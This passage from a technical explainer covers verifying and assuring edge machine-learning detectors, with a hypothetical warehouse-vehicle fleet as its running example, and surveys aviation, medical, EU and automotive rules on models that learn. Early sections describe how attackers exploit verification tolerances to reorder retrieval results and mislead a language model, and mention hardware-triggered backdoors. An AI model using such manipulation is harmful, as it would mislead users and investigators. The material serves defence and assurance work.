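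Suppose the verifier recomputes each vector and accepts the supplied one if the angle between them is at most $\alpha$. If the right document is at an angle $\theta_g$ from the question and its closest rival is at $\theta_c$, an attacker can turn the rival's vector towards the question by $\alpha$ and put it first whenever

$$\theta_c - \theta_g < \alpha.$$

With angles of 40° and 42°, a tolerance of 2.6° is enough for the attack and a tolerance of 1° is not. The table shows the share of questions exposed in one standard collection, among those the system would otherwise match to the right document:

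| Accepted angle | Larger text model | Smaller text model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04° (rounding differences between x86 and ARM) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2.6° | 25% | 17% |
| 25.3° (differences between INT8 and FP32) | 100% | 98% |

Across five collections, up to 5.5% of questions were exposed at the rounding level, mostly because some documents had exact duplicates. Without the duplicates, the figure was at most 1.2%. These numbers assume that the attacker knows the question. At 2.6°, an attacker who knew only similar questions succeeded for 5% and 2% of questions. In a full test on the Raspberry Pi, an attack within the INT8 tolerance lowered the language model's share of correct answers from 75% to 39%. The researchers' company develops commercial software in this area.

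For the hypothetical detector, the margin bound implies that if a verifier accepts scores that are off by up to $t$, an attacker can flip any answer with a margin below $2t$ without being noticed. With the margins assumed earlier for the fleet, a tolerance of 0.01 exposes 144 million images a year, compared with 7,200 for rounding differences alone.

*TAO* keeps the tolerance small by setting a separate one for each operation in the network. Each tolerance is three times the difference measured in that operation's results among four types of Nvidia GPU. If a verifier disputes an answer, the two sides compare intermediate results, narrow the disagreement to one operation and check only that. Recording the intermediate results added 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter language model.

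The researchers then attacked two language models and an image classifier by changing the intermediate results within the allowed limits. Under the measured limits, none of the 1,250 attempts per network succeeded, and none of 1,000 honest runs raised a dispute. Limits based on the worst possible rounding were much looser. For the easiest targets to reach, they allowed 58.6% of attacks to succeed on one language model and 12.6% on the other. A tighter statistical version reduced these rates to 0% and 2.4%. No attack on the image classifier succeeded under any of these limits.

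These results are more reassuring than those for text search, but the tests used inputs chosen at random from ordinary datasets. An attacker who can choose an image very close to a decision boundary needs a much smaller tolerance to change the result. For a safety investigation, exact replay is better if the board can repeat its own results. Otherwise, the tolerance should be based on measured differences between boards of the same type, and the verifier should treat borderline cases as unresolved.

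### What the vehicle has to record

*TAO* also offers a starting point for an incident record. With each answer, the provider publishes

$$C = H(\text{weights} \,\|\, \text{network structure} \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y) \,\|\, \text{details}),$$

where $H$ is a hash, $x$ the input, $y$ the output and $\|$ means "followed by". The details include the device type, kernel versions and number formats. This fixes what the provider claims to have run. An accident investigator needs more, because nobody can turn a hash back into an image.

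| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Input | The exact numbers that entered the network, and the camera's settings |
| Model | Its hash, with a copy of every released version in an archive |
| Execution environment | Processor, runtime and driver versions, threads, batch size, number format and the kernels that actually ran |
| Settings | INT8 scales, score threshold and rules for selecting boxes |
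| Output | Raw scores and boxes, the final decision and any action by a monitor |
| Timing | When the camera took the image, when the answer arrived, clock speeds and dropped images |
| Learned state | All parameters and running averages that the device has changed |

A frozen detector does not learn on the device, so it has no learned state to record. If a device retrains only a last layer with 1,026 parameters, each copy of that layer takes about 4 kB, so the device can store a copy after every update. A copy of a whole network with 11.2 million parameters takes 45 MB.

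Images take up most of the space. For one vehicle in the invented fleet, suppose each network input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 bytes. The other data takes perhaps 500 bytes per image, because the vehicle can store its environment and settings once per start and refer to them by hash.

| What the vehicle keeps | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, outputs and timing for every image | 72 million × 500 bytes | 36 GB a year |
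| Inputs from the last hour of operation | 36,000 × 150,528 bytes | 5.4 GB, overwritten continuously |
| Inputs from 40 seconds around each of 1,000 events a year | 400,000 × 150,528 bytes | 60 GB a year |
| For comparison, every input | 72 million × 150,528 bytes | 10.8 TB a year |

The data in the first three rows adds up to about 100 GB a year, which fits on an inexpensive drive. Original camera images would take much more space. Forty seconds of uncompressed video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs 2.5 GB, so the vehicle might keep it only for collisions and emergency stops. Without the original images, investigators can't tell whether the software that shrinks them caused the error.

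Which events trigger a recording matters more than the size of the drive. An emergency stop can trigger one automatically, but a person the model fails to detect usually can't. If that person steps aside, the only useful trigger may be a staff member pressing a button within the hour. After that, the vehicle overwrites the image, and the remaining hash and score can't show that anyone was there.

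The records also need protection from tampering. Each record can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. If the vehicle regularly signs the latest hash and sends it to a server, an attacker who takes over later can't rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. A compromised vehicle can still record false data. Logging also competes with the detector for memory and processor time, so engineers should run their timing tests with logging switched on.

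### Replaying an incident

An investigator checks the signatures and the chain of hashes, then loads the archived model and settings onto a board of the same type. The investigator runs the stored input through the model several times, with restarts in between.

If every replay matches the recorded output byte for byte, the approved model does give that answer for that input, and the cause is probably in the model, the image or the decision rule. If the replays match one another but not the record, the investigator should suspect an unrecorded setting, a hardware fault or tampering. If the replays differ from one another, the board's results vary between runs, so a small mismatch with the record is weak evidence of any of these problems.

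The next step is to replay the input on the other board type. If the two boards give different decisions, the image may have been a borderline case, or someone may have altered the model to exploit the difference between the boards. Testing more images of the same scene can help show which happened, since *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes attacks on particular chosen images. The operator therefore has to keep boards of both types in working order, with their old software, for as long as an accident might need investigating.

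## Presenting the case to a regulator or assessor

The operator of the hypothetical fleet now has test results, timing measurements and logs of what ran. An assessor must decide whether this evidence justifies letting 1,000 vehicles drive among people. Engineers usually present such evidence as an assurance case, which states a claim, the operating conditions in which it should hold, the evidence for it and the argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, so the assessor doesn't have to find them all without help.

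### A short case for the warehouse detector

The claim should be about harm, because accuracy does not measure how safe people in the warehouse are. For the hypothetical fleet, the claim could be that a vehicle hits a person less than once in 10 million hours, whichever type of board it carries.

The operating conditions might be indoor aisles, a measured range of lighting, a dry floor, clean lenses, and a top speed of 2 metres a second, halved wherever shelves could hide someone. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests also asking what a system should not be used for. Here the answer would include outdoor loading bays.

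The argument combines the detector with the separate laser scanner. Suppose a vehicle has a person in its path once an hour. The detector misses at most one person in 10,000, and the scanner fails to stop the vehicle in at most one in 1,000 of those misses. The rate of collisions per hour is then at most

$$1 \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}.$$

The scanner's figure refers only to people the detector has already missed, so the multiplication doesn't assume that the two fail independently.

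| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in 10,000 | 30,000 varied encounters without a miss, many of them staged | The tests left out a kind of scene that occurs on site |
| The scanner fails in at most one in 1,000 of those misses | 3,000 successful stops in scenes that defeat the detector | Dust covers both the scanner and the camera |
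| Both board types decide alike and on time | Stored images replayed on both boards, with timing under full load | All the tests ran on one board type |
| The vehicles run the version that engineers tested | Signed updates, attestation and records of the kernels | The runtime silently falls back to other kernels |
| The evidence stays valid | Frozen parameters, tests before each update and site inspections | The staff get new uniforms |

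The assessor can quantify some of these doubts. The white-coat scene appears in one in 50,000 images, or 0.72 images an hour. If each encounter lasts 100 images and the person is in the vehicle's path, the detector misses 0.0072 people an hour for this reason alone, which is 72 times the limit. A test of 30,000 encounters with a realistic mix of scenes would contain about 216 of these misses. If the operator reports none, either the test site had no such scenes or nobody noticed the misses.

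The operator could retrain the detector, or require everyone on site to wear an orange vest and add that to the operating conditions. To rely on the scanner instead, the operator would have to show that it fails in at most one of about 73,000 of the detector's misses, which would take far more than 3,000 stops.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious failures come from components that work correctly but interact in ways nobody foresaw, often because engineers drew the system boundary too narrowly. For example, a case that covers only the vehicle would overlook staff who tape over a scanner because the vehicle stops too often.

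### When the evidence comes from one type of board

Suppose all 30,000 encounters took place with the newer board. They support the claim for 500 vehicles. The older board might give the same answers too late. If late answers make vehicles with the older board miss one person in 100, the average for the fleet is

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.01}{2} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 50 times the claimed limit, even though every test result was correct.

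Dividing the test equally between the boards has limited benefit. With 15,000 encounters on each and no misses, the operator can claim an average of one miss in 10,000 encounters for the fleet, but only one in 5,000 for each board type. Someone who works at a site where every vehicle has the worse board faces a higher risk than the fleet average.

The operator can either run 30,000 encounters on each board or argue that the evidence can be pooled because the boards' outputs, timing and cameras match. The operator needs to renew that argument whenever one board gets a new runtime.

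### Guarding the model or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to build such a case. In the dependability view, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and rely on defence in depth: several layers of protection, some simple enough to understand fully. In the trustworthiness view, engineers try to assure the component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and built-in restrictions.

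The two views differ in how much credit the argument takes for the detector. For the invented fleet, with one person in the path each hour, the same target of $10^{-7}$ leads to very different tests:

| Credit for the detector | Share of people the detector may miss | Share of those misses in which the scanner may fail | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1 in 10 million | 30 million scanner stops |
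| Some | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 encounters and 3,000 stops |
| Full | 1 in 10 million | All | 30 million encounters |

The best argument for the dependability view is that engineers can know much more about the scanner than its test results. They can read its braking program, list the ways its parts can break and calculate the stopping distance, so they don't need to run all 30 million stops. Bloomfield and Rushby see no way to do this for neural networks at present, and call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They compare their approach with older methods for using purchased software of uncertain origin in critical systems. A guarded design also makes updates easier, because a new detector does not invalidate the evidence about the brakes.

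A guard, however, can protect people only from dangers it can detect. Because the scanner can't tell people from boxes, it must either stop for every box beside the aisle or wait until a person is in the way, when it may be too late. On a public road, a guard has to recognise other road users and predict where they will go, which usually takes another learned model that must also be assured. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty and conclude that both views are needed, with a range of designs between them. They criticise work on trustworthiness for often failing to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is necessary.

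In the warehouse, the dependability view leads to a scanner with its own processor and power supply, low speeds near shelves, and a detector used only to slow the vehicle early. The trustworthiness view leads to heavy spending on data and staged scenes, a smaller network that verification tools can handle, one type of board, and narrower operating conditions. Each update is then expensive because the whole case depends on the model. The first design is easier to defend for a vehicle that can stop safely. It is weaker for an aircraft, which has no equivalent of a safe stop in flight.

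EASA's September 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it must be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on output that hasn't been verified.

### Aviation starts with frozen models

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) builds on the distinction between learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, and learning AI, which keeps changing. For learned AI, the developer completes the assurance before anyone uses the system. The developer may then collect data in service and train a better version offline, but each new version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated.

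This approach doesn't work for learning AI, because nobody can assess every version. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or continue during operation. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says new regulations may be needed, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI. These regulations specify results, such as equipment performing its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. But the FAA considers its detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, because developers can't trace a network's weights to higher-level requirements. In Europe, EASA concluded that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover the explainability of AI, and proposed a special condition to address this.

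The FAA's roadmap deliberately avoids the phrase "trust in AI". The agency wants people to treat AI as a tool so that responsibility stays with the designer. It warns that calling AI a copilot would mislead pilots about how it can fail.

Aviation assigns each function one of five development assurance levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The FAA wants to gain experience with AI at the lower levels first. It also accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others. For example, level D may be enough for a small drone system whose failure could cause a loss of control.

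The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 is similarly cautious. As SAE International and EUROCAE presented it in August 2025, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, and only up to level C, the level for failures with a "major" effect. Developers can't use it for a model that the safety assessment places above level C, which normally includes models whose failure could kill someone. However, aviation practice can allow a lower level for a component if an independent component protects against its errors, so the limit favours designs with this protection.

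The draft treats the model and the data processing it needs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", whether they run in hardware or software. This suits edge devices, where a change in image preparation can matter more than a change in arithmetic. The first issue does not cover information security or human factors, so an applicant has to deal with them separately.

The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but an earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, has a target date of June 2027. According to GlobalSpec's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee decided early on not to address systems that keep learning in operation until after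 the first standard.

### EASA's two documents

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed AI specifications meant to bring the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them.

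*Navigating the Runway*, in the trade magazine Halldale, quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted" in certified environments at this stage. Developers have to train offline, introduce each update through a controlled and documented process, and monitor the system in service for falling performance. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone-rules blog 120magl, the clause on scope excludes both online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

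The specifications are not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to the comments when AVweb published *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions, but not learning in operation. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it and assess it like any other learned model, so its addition does not imply that aircraft may learn in flight.

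*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different. Under both, an applicant should bring a frozen model.

### Medical devices can have changes approved in advance

The FDA allows more flexibility through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The guidance asks for three things:

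1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
2. A protocol for making and testing the change, with the data, the retraining method, the acceptance criteria and the update procedure.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that analyses live ultrasound images of the heart and shows the user how to move the probe to get a better view. The rule the FDA created for this type of device requires a detailed protocol for future changes. The manufacturer must identify how large a change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and must specify the performance measures, acceptance criteria and methods of analysis.

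A plan for such a device might allow the manufacturer to retrain the guidance on scans from more patients. The manufacturer would train the new version, test it on separate scans and check whether the resulting heart images met the plan's quality criteria. If they did, the manufacturer could release the new version and document the change. Otherwise, users would keep the old version. Extending the guidance to scans of another organ would change the device's intended use and therefore require a new submission.

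A plan therefore permits the release of models that pass an agreed test, but not unrestricted learning on the device. The FDA's guidance does not rule out automatic updates or versions that differ between devices, but the manufacturer has to specify and test them under the same protocol. A device that learns alone therefore needs trustworthy labels and enough test cases on the device itself, and the technical gates described earlier are weakest in these two areas.

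The FAA's roadmap requires each new model to go through assurance, whereas under a change plan the FDA judges the test before the new model exists. The FDA's approach makes updates faster but relies more on the original test, which may miss a new kind of error.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also covers high-risk systems that keep learning. Article 15(4) requires their developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation, and to take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A vehicle that trains on its own "no person" answers would have such a loop.

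Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act, after a substantial modification. Systems that continue to learn are exempt only for changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, though the assessor may be an independent body or, for some systems, the provider.

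The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, most high-risk requirements applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. A manufacturer should check the current consolidated text for the binding dates rather than rely on the 2024 original. According to IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, the proposal would also drop a prescribed common plan for monitoring products after sale.

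Neither article applies directly to aircraft or cars. Instead, the Act requires lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write each sector's rules, so EASA is preparing its own specifications.

### Road vehicles and nuclear plants

Carmakers divide the problem between two main standards. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that alters a weight. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the function isn't good enough for the situation. If the invented detector were in a car, the white-coat fault would fall under ISO 21448, since the network would be working as its developers had built it.

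ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this work to AI and covers the safety argument, the data and monitoring after release. These standards describe how to do safety work, but following them does not authorise a vehicle or permit it to learn in operation. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

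For nuclear plants in the UK, the most detailed recent source is Adelard's March 2026 report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is a contractor's advice and not the regulator's guidance. Adelard argues that using a continuously learning system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. It therefore assumes, unless stated otherwise, that the model finishes training before deployment.

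A strict limit on how far the parameters can move would leave fewer possible changes to assess, but the operator would still have to show that every model within the limit is safe.

| Source | Learning in operation | Approval or assurance in advance | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Research topic, with no established route | Each version of a learned model | Describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic |
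| SAE International and EUROCAE draft | Outside the first issue | The model and its data processing, up to level C | Treats a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07, as described by Halldale | Not permitted at this stage | The system, with controlled changes for updates | Expects performance checks and traceable records |
| FDA change plans | Possible only within an authorised plan | The planned changes and their tests | Asks whether all devices will get the same version |
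| EU AI Act | Allowed, with control of feedback loops | Planned changes, at the first conformity assessment | Requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life |
| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | No permission either way | Depends on each country's vehicle rules | ISO 26262 addresses interference between programs, including in timing |
| Adelard's nuclear report | Likely infeasible to assure in most cases | Evidence for a model trained before deployment | Assumes that the model does not change in operation |

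The last column sets no numerical limit on how far two boards may differ, so the applicant has to propose and justify one. For the hypothetical fleet, the applicant would need to state the largest score difference found between the boards, the share of images with margins small enough for that difference to matter, and the longest run of late answers on each board. An assessor can challenge those figures or ask for a longer test, but could do neither with a bare statement that the detector is "deterministic".
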